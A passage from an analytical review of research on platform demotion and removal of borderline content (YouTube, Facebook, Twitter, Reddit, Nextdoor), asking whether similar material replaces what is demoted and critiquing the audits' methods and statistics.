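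To find the conspiracy videos among them, the researchers trained a classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. They looked for videos that explain events as secret plots, contradict the scientific consensus, rely on supposedly privileged information and can't be disproved. The classifier used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments, and gave the comments more weight than everything else combined. It had a precision of 78% and a recall of 86% on 340 videos the researchers labelled by hand.

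That recall is probably too high. The researchers picked the 340 test videos so that their scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas most videos in an ordinary feed would score near 0. Even if only a few in a hundred low-scoring videos are conspiratorial, the total missed could be large.

Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018. Their share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% at the start of June. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated a weighted share, in which recommendations count for more if they appear beside a widely viewed video. It peaked at about 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then partly recovered. By the end of the study, it was 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy.

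The audit also found a decline, but a smaller net one than YouTube claimed. The two figures are compatible because YouTube measured watch time of everything it considers borderline, across the whole site, while Faddoul and colleagues counted conspiracy videos recommended beside news and information videos. Both figures also start from January 2019, soon after what the researchers call a "conspiracy boom", so some of the decline might have happened without any demotion, as interest in the latest theories faded.

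In a March 2020 *New York Times* report on the research, a YouTube spokesperson called the study's list of channels subjective and unrepresentative of what is popular on the site. The researchers replied that they had chosen the most popular and recommended news-related channels. YouTube had made a similar complaint about Chaslot's earlier work in October 2019, adding that a list based on popular content would have led to different conclusions.

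The charge of subjectivity is weak, since an automated process selected all but 43 of the channels. YouTube is right that the channels don't represent the whole site, so the 10% peak is not an estimate for all of YouTube. This matters less for the trend, because the researchers followed nearly the same channels throughout.

The spokesperson's other objection is harder to answer. The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so none depended on a viewing history, whereas most people's recommendations do. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton University computer scientist who reviewed the study for the *New York Times*, considered this a valid way to track the rate of conspiracy recommendations over time, but said the study could not support conclusions about the effect on users.

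### What the net fall implies

The researchers counted conspiracy videos without using YouTube's classifier, so their count includes videos that YouTube missed as well as those it flagged. This count can give a rough limit on σ.

Suppose there were 100 conspiracy recommendations before the demotion and 60 after it, a fall of 40%. If YouTube had demoted all 100, the 60 that remained would all be replacements, and σ would be 0.6. If it had demoted only 50, the other 50 would still be there, so only 10 of the 50 freed places could have gone to conspiracy videos, and σ would be 0.2. Demoting any number below 100 gives a σ below 0.6, and harmless videos demoted by mistake would also lower it. If demotion caused the whole fall, σ was therefore at most 0.6 for this kind of content in these feeds.

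There are several reasons not to rely on this limit. If fading interest caused part of the fall, σ could have been higher. The researchers also ignored any video that scored below 0.5, so if a subtler conspiracy video scoring 0.4 replaced a blatant one, their count would record only the loss of the blatant one. Both classifiers might easily miss the same subtle videos. Finally, the researchers used a logged-out browser, so the recommendations didn't reflect a taste for conspiracies, whereas the previous section's calculations put σ highest in the feeds of people with that taste.

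### Ten channels fall and five rise

The study does contain one sign of replacement. Ten channels, including that of the British conspiracy theorist David Icke, accounted for more than 20% of all conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Over the same period, the share of five other channels (Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool) grew from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues observed that most of the rising channels mix legitimate videos with conspiracies.

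The shrinking total explains only a small part of the rise in share. For every 100 conspiracy recommendations at the start, there were about 60 at the end, and a quarter of 60 is 15. The five channels therefore went from less than half a recommendation to about 15, while the ten went from more than 20 to almost none.

The researchers didn't show that the five channels took the ten channels' places, so 15 divided by 20 isn't a reliable estimate of σ. They picked out the five because those had already risen, and channels rise for many reasons, such as a popular new series. Some of the increase may also be a classification error. The classifier relied mainly on comments, so an ordinary Fox News report that attracted conspiracy-minded commenters could have received a high score. The researchers acknowledge that it sometimes misclassified videos debunking conspiracies as videos promoting them.

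YouTube was also promoting "authoritative" news sources. It had given them priority since 2017, and its December 2019 post lists Fox News among them. In June 2019 it said that someone watching a video that came close to breaking its rules might see more of these sources in the "watch next" panel. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that the rising channels had a "white-listed status". If so, their conspiracy videos could have gained from being on a trusted channel, whether or not YouTube had demoted anything.

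The change in recommendations also varied by topic. The researchers found few recommendations for videos about a flat Earth, miracle cures or the 9/11 attacks, which were the three examples in YouTube's announcement, and none for conspiracies about the new coronavirus. This is consistent with WIRED's *YouTube’s Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, which reports that views of Mark Sargent's flat-earth videos dropped sharply when the new system arrived. But YouTube still recommended videos claiming that aliens built the pyramids or that climate change is a hoax.

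Two cases from the *New York Times* report illustrate how this could happen within a single topic. In December 2018 and January 2019, YouTube recommended a video asking whether the French president was the Antichrist 764 times in the researchers' data, then abruptly stopped. Recommendations of Perry Stone, a televangelist who finds predictions of current events in the Bible and says world leaders worship the devil, rose steadily to nearly 8,000. Stone's videos could be unflagged replacements for the Antichrist video, but nobody has shown that YouTube recommended them in its place.

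Faddoul and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the rebound after May 2019. Creators might have learned to evade the classifier, YouTube might have been automating a manual process, or it might have relaxed its criteria because viewers were unhappy or less engaged. Only the first involves creators adapting to demotion, and the data can't distinguish between the three.

The published data also don't identify the replacements, because the researchers released only the list of starting channels, the training videos and the videos that scored above 0.5. The other recommended videos are missing, including any harmless or subtly borderline ones that moved up. No one can collect them now, because recommendations have to be recorded when they appear.

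If the researchers still have their daily lists of recommendations, someone could look for videos that suddenly disappeared from them and check which videos then appeared more often alongside the same channels. The results would be suggestive at best, because YouTube has never revealed which videos it flagged. The software also always opened a channel's latest video, so the starting point changed with every upload.

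### The Queensland count

Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology in Australia found a faster and steeper fall in recommendations of the Alternative Influence Network, a group of politically extreme channels that the researcher Rebecca Lewis had described in 2018. In a sample of 3.6 million videos, the network's channels received 7.8% of recommendations in the first two weeks of February 2019 and 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021), a study of link sharing on Twitter and Reddit, summarises these figures.

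Deleted videos can't explain a fall of 95%, because about 92% of the 40,764 videos Buntain and colleagues checked from these channels were still on YouTube in July 2019. A sudden loss of interest is also unlikely, since most of the drop came around 14 February. The timing suggests YouTube changed something that day, although it had announced no date and had described the rollout as gradual.

It is less certain whether the borderline policy caused the February drop. The examples in YouTube's January announcement were all false claims, whereas Suzor tracked a list of political channels. The conspiracy recommendations that Faddoul and colleagues tracked only began to fall steadily in April. YouTube may have demoted different kinds of content at different times, or a separate change to how it recommends political channels may have caused the February drop.

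After the fall, more than 7% of the sampled recommendations went to other channels instead. A count based on a fixed list can't show whether those channels were television news, cooking or political channels much like the demoted ones. Recommendations to a similar channel that was too new or too small for Lewis's list would be counted in the other 99.6%.

The Queensland data could still be better than the Berkeley data for finding replacements, if the full lists of recommendations survive. When most of a change happens around one day, creators have no time to respond and viewers' tastes have little time to drift, so channels that gained recommendations in the following days probably did so because of the new ranking. People could then rate those channels against a written definition of borderline content. No one has published such an analysis.

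### What viewers with a history saw

Later researchers made up for the missing viewing histories by recruiting real viewers or training automated accounts. They did this after the 2019 change, so they describe what the new system recommended but don't compare it with the old one. They also had to define problematic content themselves, since YouTube doesn't publish its labels.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the videos participants watched and the recommendations YouTube showed beside them. Among participants who did not subscribe to an "alternative" or "extremist" channel, 3% followed a recommendation to a video from one. Most viewing of these channels came from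 a small group of people with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites.

This is good evidence that YouTube seldom introduced new viewers to well-known channels of this kind in 2020, though the researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound. It also shows that subscribers were a large part of the audience, and YouTube's 70% figure excludes recommendations to them.

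Chen and colleagues combined existing expert lists to classify 322 channels as alternative and 290 as extremist. These categories are quite different from YouTube's idea of borderline content. Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for about a fifth of the time that participants spent on alternative videos. The researchers classified every channel that was neither on these lists nor a mainstream news outlet as "other", a category they note may include extremist channels that the experts missed. If demotion had moved viewers to obscure channels with the same message, the researchers would have counted those views as "other".

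*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts, which can follow recommendations further than most people would. Each account first watched videos of one political leaning, then recorded its homepage and followed a trail of "up next" recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology along the trail, but a growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels. This increase was largest for right-leaning accounts.

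YouTube's demotion therefore did not keep such channels out of personalised recommendations, and an audit measuring only ideology could miss them. Haroon and colleagues again used their own standard and judged channels rather than individual videos, so they can't tell whether YouTube's classifier missed the videos, scored them too low to act on, or correctly judged them not borderline.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' preferences. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations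 by fixed rules, such as always taking the top one.

In 2021 and 2022, when the researchers collected the histories, YouTube's recommendations led the accounts that followed them to less partisan videos, on average, than the real people had chosen for themselves. The difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

The results from the four accounts do not isolate the effect of demotion, because all four were subject to whatever demotion YouTube applied. The researchers also measured partisanship and gave every video on a channel the same score, so a video about aliens and the pyramids could count as moderate. To see which videos replace demoted ones, researchers would need accounts with identical histories, half of them with demotion switched off, and only YouTube can switch it off.

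In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had some accounts switch from far-right to moderate news. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. The sidebar might therefore soon stop recommending similar videos to a viewer who loses interest when the demoted ones disappear, but continue recommending them to a viewer whose recent history includes unflagged substitutes.

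Results also depended on the topic and on where researchers looked. Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, found that YouTube suggested more pseudoscience on old topics such as the flat Earth than on COVID-19. Faddoul and colleagues had seen very little flat-earth material beside news videos, but Papadamou tested accounts with different viewing histories and included search results, where demoted videos can still appear. The search results contained more pseudoscience than the homepage or the recommendations beside videos.

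Established news outlets probably took at least some of the recommendation slots that demoted videos lost. Matamoros‐Fernández, Gray and colleagues (*What's "Up Next"?*, 2021) tracked logged-out recommendations from new videos about the coronavirus, feminism and beauty for six weeks in March and April 2020. They found signs that YouTube was boosting authoritative outlets, but it also continued to recommend misleading and controversial videos. They judged authority partly by a channel's subscriber count and how often it posted, which may not match YouTube's criteria.

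### Audits since 2025

YouTube reported making hundreds of changes to its recommendations in the year before January 2019 alone, so audits like these, from 2020 or 2022, are a poor guide to the present system.

Newer audits cover formats that the early ones did not, but they have not measured what replaces demoted content. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, used more than 404,000 videos to study YouTube's short-video feed. They simulated viewers who watched, skipped or scrolled quickly, and measured how closely the recommendations stayed on topic. They did not measure borderline content by YouTube's standard or their own. Topic consistency still matters for σ because a feed that stays on topic is more likely to replace demoted videos with similar ones.

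Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, came closer to testing the effect of demotion because they did the demoting themselves. They trained automated accounts on histories in which 0%, 25% or 50% of the videos were harmful, then ran 30 rounds of recommendations. In some conditions, their software moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list before the account chose what to watch. In others, it replaced them with harmless videos. The researchers recorded YouTube's original recommendations in each round to see how the accounts' choices affected later recommendations.

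Moving harmful videos down worked better than replacing them with other videos. In one comparison, the harmful share of YouTube's recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without intervention and fell by 0.9 points when the software moved harmful videos down. The benefit was mostly on the homepage. The researchers suggest that moving videos down steers an account toward harmless interests that YouTube has already inferred, while the replacements had no connection to those interests. If they are right, the video that takes a harmful video's place affects later recommendations as well as the current one.

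The researchers' definition of harm covered physical harm, sexual content, and hate and harassment. These categories match YouTube's rules for removing videos, not its standard for borderline content. The researchers also used classifiers to identify harmful videos, so similar material that the classifiers missed could have increased without appearing in the results.

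## Before-and-after studies of sharing and engagement

The links and reactions people post stay public long after the recommendations that may have prompted them are gone, so researchers can later compare the months before a demotion policy with the months after it. But people share or react to only a small part of what they watch, often for reasons unrelated to what a platform recommends.

After YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend borderline content less, Buntain and colleagues found that people on other sites posted fewer links to videos that YouTube was apparently demoting. Links to other videos from conspiracy-oriented channels didn't decline, and on Reddit they increased. The researchers suggested that YouTube might have recommended these videos in place of some of the demoted ones.

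### Links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit

The researchers searched about 827 million tweets from Twitter's public 1% sample and 79 million Reddit submissions for links to YouTube. The posts were from October 2018 to May 2019, roughly four months on either side of the announcement. The researchers had to guess which videos YouTube was demoting, so they compared four groups.

The first group was 6,752 videos labelled as conspiracies, from a list that Faddoul and colleagues had compiled from YouTube's recommendations. The second was the 40,764 videos from the Alternative Influence Network. Outside audits had found YouTube recommending both groups less often. There was no such evidence for the third group, about 85,800 videos from 80 conspiracy-oriented channels. The fourth group, about 790,000 videos from mainstream news channels, was the control.

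For each group on each site, the researchers fitted this equation to the daily number of links:

ln(v_g,t + 1) = β₁ ln(v_t + 1) + β₂ ln(v_g,t−1 + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

Here v_g,t is the number of links to the group's videos on day t, and v_t is the number of links to any YouTube video that day. The β₂ term allows for carry-over, since videos shared one day tend to be shared again the next. T is 0 before 25 January 2019 and 1 from then on, so β₃ measures a one-off jump or drop, called a change in level. The variable d is the number of days since the announcement, so β₄ measures a gradual change, or trend. Small coefficients work roughly as percentages, so a β₄ of −0.003 means about 0.3% fewer links with each day.

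YouTube had said its change would be gradual, so the researchers expected demotion to affect the trend rather than the level. They first tried the equation on the recommendations that Faddoul and colleagues had recorded, and it detected the known decline in conspiracy videos. They then applied it to Twitter and Reddit, and the results are below. An asterisk marks a coefficient statistically significant at the 5% level.

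| Video group | Twitter level | Twitter daily trend | Reddit level | Reddit daily trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as conspiracies | 0.125 | −0.0079* | 0.059 | −0.0059* |
| Alternative Influence Network | 0.078 | −0.0036* | 0.124 | −0.0033* |
| Conspiracy-oriented channels | 0.047 | −0.0003 | 0.163* | −0.0008 |
| Mainstream news | −0.051 | 0.0023* | 0.097* | 0.0012* |

Averaged over the two sites, links to the labelled videos fell by about 0.7% a day and links to the network's videos by about 0.3%. At those rates, links to the labelled videos would fall by almost 60% over the 126 days to the end of May, and links to the network's videos by just over 30%. Carry-over would make both falls larger.

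The timing is stronger evidence of a link with demotion for the labelled videos than for the network. Sharing of the labelled videos dropped in April, when YouTube's recommendations of conspiracy videos also began to fall steadily. Sharing of the network's videos dropped only in May, three months after YouTube's recommendations of the network had collapsed. However, people may have shared the labelled videos less because the videos were getting older, since sharing tends to decline with age. The videos came from a fixed list of those YouTube had recommended, and many were probably new in late 2018, when it recommended conspiracy videos most often.

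Links to the conspiracy-oriented channels had no significant trend on Reddit or Twitter. Their level rose by about 16% on Reddit, more than three times the standard error, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise of about 5% on Twitter was not significant.

### Two explanations for the rise

Buntain and colleagues proposed two explanations. The channels may have adapted to YouTube's policy by making milder videos and deleting or hiding the ones most likely to break its guidelines. Many of the labelled videos had been deleted or made private by the time the researchers collected the channels' output. Alternatively, YouTube may have filled the demoted videos' places in recommendations with milder videos from the same channels, since these appealed to the same audience. The researchers called this "more troubling", but they couldn't test it without knowing whether YouTube replaces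 a demoted video with the next most similar one or with something more wholesome.

If milder videos filled the places freed by demotion, links to them should have kept rising as YouTube demoted more videos. The researchers expected demotion itself to produce a falling trend for the same reason. In the equation, however, the whole increase on Reddit comes at the date of the announcement, and the trend afterwards is flat or slightly falling. Most of the fall in conspiracy recommendations came later, in the spring.

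Mainstream news also rose in level on Reddit, by 0.097, compared with 0.163 for the conspiracy-oriented channels. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.066 has a standard error of about 0.065, so it could easily be due to chance. Both estimates come from the same site and days, so they may not be independent, and the true standard error could be smaller or larger. The trends weaken the case for replacement further, because mainstream news kept gaining about 0.12% a day. Even if the trend for the conspiracy-oriented channels was exactly zero, the total increase for mainstream news would have passed theirs after about 55 days, in late March.

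Mainstream news may be a poor control. YouTube was promoting established outlets at the time, and Buntain and colleagues acknowledged that news might have replaced some of the demoted videos. Similar increases in the two groups could therefore mean that both benefited from demotion, or that neither did and Reddit users were just posting more links to news and politics.

The equation also lacks a term for any trend that existed before the announcement. A standard interrupted time series has one, as does the version in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Reddit. Without it, steady growth could appear in the results as a sudden jump, because a group that was already growing in late 2018 would average more links after January than before. All four groups have a positive level on Reddit, including the two that YouTube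 was apparently demoting. The Alternative Influence Network's figure, 0.124, is only just short of significance. Something other than replacement may therefore have raised all four.

The missing videos could also have contributed to the apparent rise in sharing. If a channel deleted a video before the researchers collected its output, they couldn't count any links to that video, even those from 2018. Most deleted videos were probably older, so the gaps would reduce the earlier counts more than the later ones. The researchers also didn't adjust for how many videos each group uploaded, so extra uploads by the 80 channels in the spring would also have made sharing appear to rise.

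### A different pattern in the first version

In the first public version of the paper, Buntain and colleagues found the increase on Twitter instead of Reddit. The level of links to conspiracy videos rose by about 27% on Twitter, while the increase on Reddit was not significant. That version used a different set of conspiracy videos, 2,070 that were popular in three of Reddit's conspiracy forums, and used makeup videos as the control.

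The two versions track different videos, so they don't contradict each other. The estimated level for conspiracy material is positive on both sites in both versions, which is some evidence that its sharing didn't fall. But the difference between Reddit and Twitter isn't reliable in either version. Assuming again that the estimates are independent, it is about 1.8 standard errors in the final version and 1.0 in the first. An explanation that depends on Reddit users behaving differently from Twitter users would therefore have little support.

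Twitter's figures are harder to interpret because on 1 February 2019, a week after the announcement, YouTube removed a feature that let creators automatically tweet their activity, such as new uploads. YouTube links immediately became much rarer on Twitter. The equation adjusts for the overall drop, but it can't correct for any differences in how much each kind of creator had used the feature.

Neither version measured views. A video could lose most of its casual viewers when YouTube stops recommending it and still get as many links from devoted fans. A channel's milder videos could also gain views without gaining links, if YouTube recommends them more often to people who never post links. Buntain and colleagues argue that mistakes in sorting the videos would mostly hide real effects. That is reasonable for the declines they found, but a group that mixes demoted videos with possible replacements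 can't show how much each kind gained or lost.

The Reddit increase is therefore a good reason to look for replacement, but only weak evidence that it happened. In a website summary of the work by Buntain and colleagues, their research centre suggests that demotion "may unintentionally push less overtly harmful conspiratorial content". Buntain and colleagues are more cautious in the published abstract, where they raise concerns only about how creators respond.

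### Facebook groups and websites with reduced reach

YouTube's policy could leave a channel's milder videos eligible for recommendation. Facebook, by contrast, reduces the distribution of everything posted by a page, group or website that repeatedly shares false information. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two false items within 90 days were enough to trigger this. Any replacements for the demoted posts would then have to come from other pages, groups or websites.

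Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, estimated the effect of this policy on engagement, the sum of reactions (including likes), comments and shares. They found groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's notice of reduced distribution and compared engagement in the 30 days before and after the notice. Engagement per post fell by 16% in the median group. They also used fact-checkers' records to identify 138 groups that had probably been demoted for part of 2021. In the median group, engagement per post was 31% lower during the periods of probable demotion. For websites, the equivalent fall in engagement per article was 41% in one set of fact-checks and 47% in another.

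These are probably underestimates, because the researchers didn't have all of Facebook's fact-checks and so sometimes misjudged when it was demoting an account. The fall in groups' engagement also fits the timing of the policy. Earlier work by two of the researchers found no such fall in 2019 and 2020, and Facebook appears to have begun widely applying the rule to groups in February 2021.

Yet total engagement with the groups showed no downward trend during 2021. The websites' total did fall from mid-2020, but engagement with the same sites also fell on Twitter, where Facebook's policy didn't apply. The researchers therefore couldn't conclude that demotion reduced engagement in the long run.

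The flat total for 2021 covers all the groups, including those that Facebook wasn't demoting at the time, so it doesn't show that the demoted groups made up for their lost reach. The groups that reported a notice didn't post more afterward. Their median output fell from 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, though this could be chance. If their output was unchanged, a 16% loss per post means a 16% loss in total over the following month. If it did fall by that much, the total loss was closer to 30%, though combining medians in this way is only approximate.

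If someone belongs to three groups that share vaccine rumours and Facebook demotes one of them, posts from the other two may move up, leaving that person's total engagement about the same. This could explain the flat line, but so could rising interest that offset a real loss, or demotions too few and too brief to affect a yearly trend. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether engagement rises in similar groups when Facebook demotes one that shares many of their members, which Vincent and colleagues didn't do.

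The researchers compared what the notified groups posted before and after the notice. At the median, 10% of the groups' links went to websites with low credibility ratings in both periods. Deleting the false item was easier for administrators than changing their habits, and Facebook told them in the notice that deletion could help restore the group's distribution. The measure is too crude to detect a group that switched from outright falsehoods to insinuation, because it relies on ratings of whole websites rather than individual claims.

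### When Facebook demoted news

Meta later used demotion much more widely on Facebook, demoting news and political content in people's feeds from 2021 until it reversed the policy in January 2025. This content is not borderline, but the policy shows what can happen when a platform demotes a very large category. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations with about 396,000 posts from 21 large non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

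Between 2021 and 2024, average reactions to news posts fell by 78%, while reactions to non-news posts rose by 78%. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and visits to a sample of their websites stayed fairly stable. No parallel decline appeared on other social media, so a general loss of interest in news is an unlikely cause.

Unrelated content, such as sports and shopping, may have replaced some of the politics, but the matching percentages are a coincidence. The two groups started from different totals, and 21 pages can't represent everything else on Facebook. The most obvious substitutes for a news outlet would be political commentators, meme pages and friends who post about politics. Talaga and colleagues didn't track any of these, so a large move toward them would not appear in the results.

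Their design has the same problem as the mainstream news control in the YouTube study. They used the non-news pages to estimate what would have happened to news without the policy. If those pages gained because news had freed places in the feed, then the policy affected them too, and they aren't a valid control. News lost 78% of its reactions compared with its own past, and about 88% compared with the non-news pages, which gained 78%. The second figure counts the displaced attention twice, as a loss for news and as a gain for the comparison pages. Any study of demotion that uses other content on the same feed as a control runs this risk, and the risk increases with the amount of content demoted.

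Engagement with low-quality outlets fell especially sharply under the policy and rose the most when it ended, so their audience evidently still wanted their content. Any content that replaced the demoted posts should have lost engagement when those posts returned. That decline would be hard to identify here, because reactions to news had already begun to recover around the November 2024 election and the data end on 13 February 2025, only weeks after Meta changed its policy.

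### Removing anti-vaccine posts

Much of the evidence cited for moderation backfiring concerns removal rather than demotion. These studies are relevant because removing a post frees a place in a feed, as demoting one does. But removal also cuts off people who follow or search for an account, and it is far more visible, so it may provoke more anger and evasion. These reactions, rather than the way a ranker fills the empty place, may explain an increase in similar material after a removal.

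Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and accounts that repeatedly posted them, in late 2020. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 114 anti-vaccine pages and 92 anti-vaccine groups. (Only administrators can post on a page, but any member can post in a group.) The researchers projected each measure from its trend in the year to November 2020 and compared the projection with what happened up to February 2022. They did the same for pro-vaccine pages and groups.

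Anti-vaccine pages published about half as many posts as projected, and anti-vaccine groups about a third as many, but engagement didn't clearly fall. In groups, engagement was 33% higher than projected, although the increase was not significantly larger than in pro-vaccine groups. For pages, the best estimate was a 27% fall, but the margin of error ran from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, which is too wide to show that engagement held steady.

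The 33% figure also warrants caution, because Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) put the increase at 52% in an earlier version of the study, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*.

The posts that remained on anti-vaccine pages were reportedly more misinformative. The odds that a post discussed severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% higher than projected, and the odds for alternative medicine were 32% higher, while conspiracy theories became less common. Similar unflagged content may have replaced flagged content, if Facebook's systems recognised old conspiracy theories better than new claims about side effects. But the vaccines first became available in December 2020, just after the period used for the projections, so people would have talked more about side effects whatever Facebook removed. In anti-vaccine groups, these topics also increased,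 but less than in pro-vaccine groups, so the researchers did not attribute the change to the policy.

Broniatowski and colleagues tested the idea of displaced demand in a simulation. The simulation reproduced the later data best when they assumed that removals moved demand to the remaining pages and groups without reducing it. In the replacement formula, this would mean a high σ. But the simulation only shows that such a shift could have produced the observed totals, and increased interest in vaccines during the rollout could have produced them too.

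One result in the Facebook study involves ranking directly. In September 2020, Facebook stopped giving "angry" reactions any weight in ranking. The odds of an angry reaction on anti-vaccine pages later fell to about half of what the earlier trend predicted, while other reactions became more common. The researchers interpreted this as users finding a way around the ranking change, but it could have happened even if creators changed nothing. Once anger no longer raised a post, posts that provoked sadness or affection would have ranked higher and collected more reactions. Versions of the same anti-vaccine message that provoked those reactions could therefore gain reach.

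### Accounts near the ones removed

Twitter's removals provide the most suggestive evidence that similar accounts gain when a platform acts against one group. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022 to sort accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and introduced a "five strikes" rule for repeat offenders in March 2021.

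Under the five-strikes rule, the most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of vaccine tweets than expected from their earlier trend, while other sceptical communities produced a larger one. The odds rose roughly fivefold for a Canadian community and for one centred on doctors. The sceptical communities' combined share of the sampled tweets rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022.

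The pattern was similar after Twitter suspended 70,000 accounts on 8 January 2021, following the attack on the US Capitol. The community that included Donald Trump's account posted much less about vaccines. During the five-strikes period, two neighbouring communities of right-wing influencers and commentators posted more than predicted.

These figures are shares of a total, so a fall in one community raises the others' shares even if their members don't post more. Supporters of vaccination may also have lost interest in the subject once they were vaccinated. Retweets per follower, which avoid the first problem, rose by 12% among the influencers and 88% among the commentators, as one would expect if attention had moved from the removed accounts to similar ones.

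Nearly two years of vaccine mandates and political argument could also explain much of the increase. Broniatowski and colleagues compared the sceptical communities with pro-vaccine ones to allow for such events, but acknowledged that this meant assuming both sides would have responded equally. They deliberately avoided saying that Twitter's policy caused the increase. They were more confident that it had failed to reduce misinformation, because if it had succeeded, some opposing event must have been large and lasting enough to hide its effect.

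### Audiences that move elsewhere

People who lose access to material may also follow it to another site. In May 2020, YouTube deleted *Plandemic*, a film that made false claims about the pandemic. Buntain and colleagues found that Twitter users kept sharing YouTube copies of the film for the rest of the month and also began linking to it on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. They suggested that demotion might have avoided this by giving the film's supporters less reason to complain of censorship.

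Anti-vaccine communities on Facebook made similar moves. In the 2023 study, Broniatowski and colleagues found that links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in anti-vaccine pages and groups after November 2020. YouTube and Twitter were removing COVID-19 misinformation at the time, so some of these links probably replaced ones that no longer worked. Five of the anti-vaccine groups also changed from public to private, so the researchers could not see their later posts. In Tech Policy Press' *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation*, Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, said that without Facebook's own data, it would be hard to tell how much activity had moved to private groups or other channels.

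There is less evidence of such movement after demotion. Links to the labelled videos on Twitter and Reddit fell, but they should have increased if YouTube's viewers had shared more links there to make up for lost recommendations. Viewers may have shared links on Facebook or in private messages, which Buntain and colleagues didn't collect.

Reddit has used both bans and quarantines on the same communities. A ban deletes a forum, while a quarantine leaves it open but removes it from feeds, search results and recommendations, and makes visitors click through a warning. Russo and colleagues studied three large forums for men's movements hostile to feminism, and measured activity in r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave those movements. Activity there rose by 88% after one forum was banned and by 65% after another. There was little evidence of any increase after the quarantines.

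A ban forces every member to find something else to read, and some evidently chose a forum that opposed their old one. A quarantine lets existing members keep using the forum. According to earlier research that Russo and colleagues summarise, its main effect is a modest reduction in new members. Quarantines therefore mostly changed what Reddit showed people who had not yet joined, and none of these studies recorded what those people saw instead.

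## Experiments that change what a feed shows

A before-and-after study has to estimate what people would have seen if the platform had changed nothing. In an experiment, the researchers or the platform randomly divide users into two groups and change only one group's feeds. Both groups use the platform during the same elections and epidemics, with the same new posts available. The unchanged feeds therefore show, on average, what the changed feeds would otherwise have contained.

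This comparison shows what replaces demoted posts only if researchers record which posts move up. Most experiments so far have instead recorded how long people stayed, what they wrote or how they felt about their political opponents.

### A randomised demotion on Nextdoor

The closest test so far took place on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on borderline offensive material, each with 100,000 members.

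In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would probably vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, most likely because many people had read them before anyone complained. In a trial that began in November 2023, the company scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. It used Perspective, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the members stopped seeing anything in their feeds that scored 0.70 or more, while the other half still saw everything.

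Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Members viewed about as many posts as before, and the average toxicity of those posts didn't change significantly compared with the unfiltered group. Only about one viewed post in 1,750 in the unfiltered group had reached the threshold, so far too few posts were filtered out to tell whether equally toxic ones replaced them.

If the hidden posts scored 0.8 on average, replacing them with posts that scored 0.1 would lower a member's average by about 0.0004, while replacing them with posts that scored 0.65, just under the threshold, would lower it by about 0.0001. The trial couldn't have detected a difference that small. The published toxicity figures are also hard to interpret. They are around 38, so they can't be simple averages of scores between 0 and 1.

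A better measure would be how many times each group viewed posts that scored between, say, 0.50 and 0.69. If that number rose among members with the filter, unflagged offensive posts had taken some of the freed places. Nextdoor had already scored the posts, so this would have needed no new labelling, but Grüning and Katsaros didn't report it.

The average toxicity of the comments members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that the hidden comments were not replaced by equally toxic ones. The evidence is weak, however, because this was the only one of 13 such outcomes to change, and one significant result among 13 could be due to chance.

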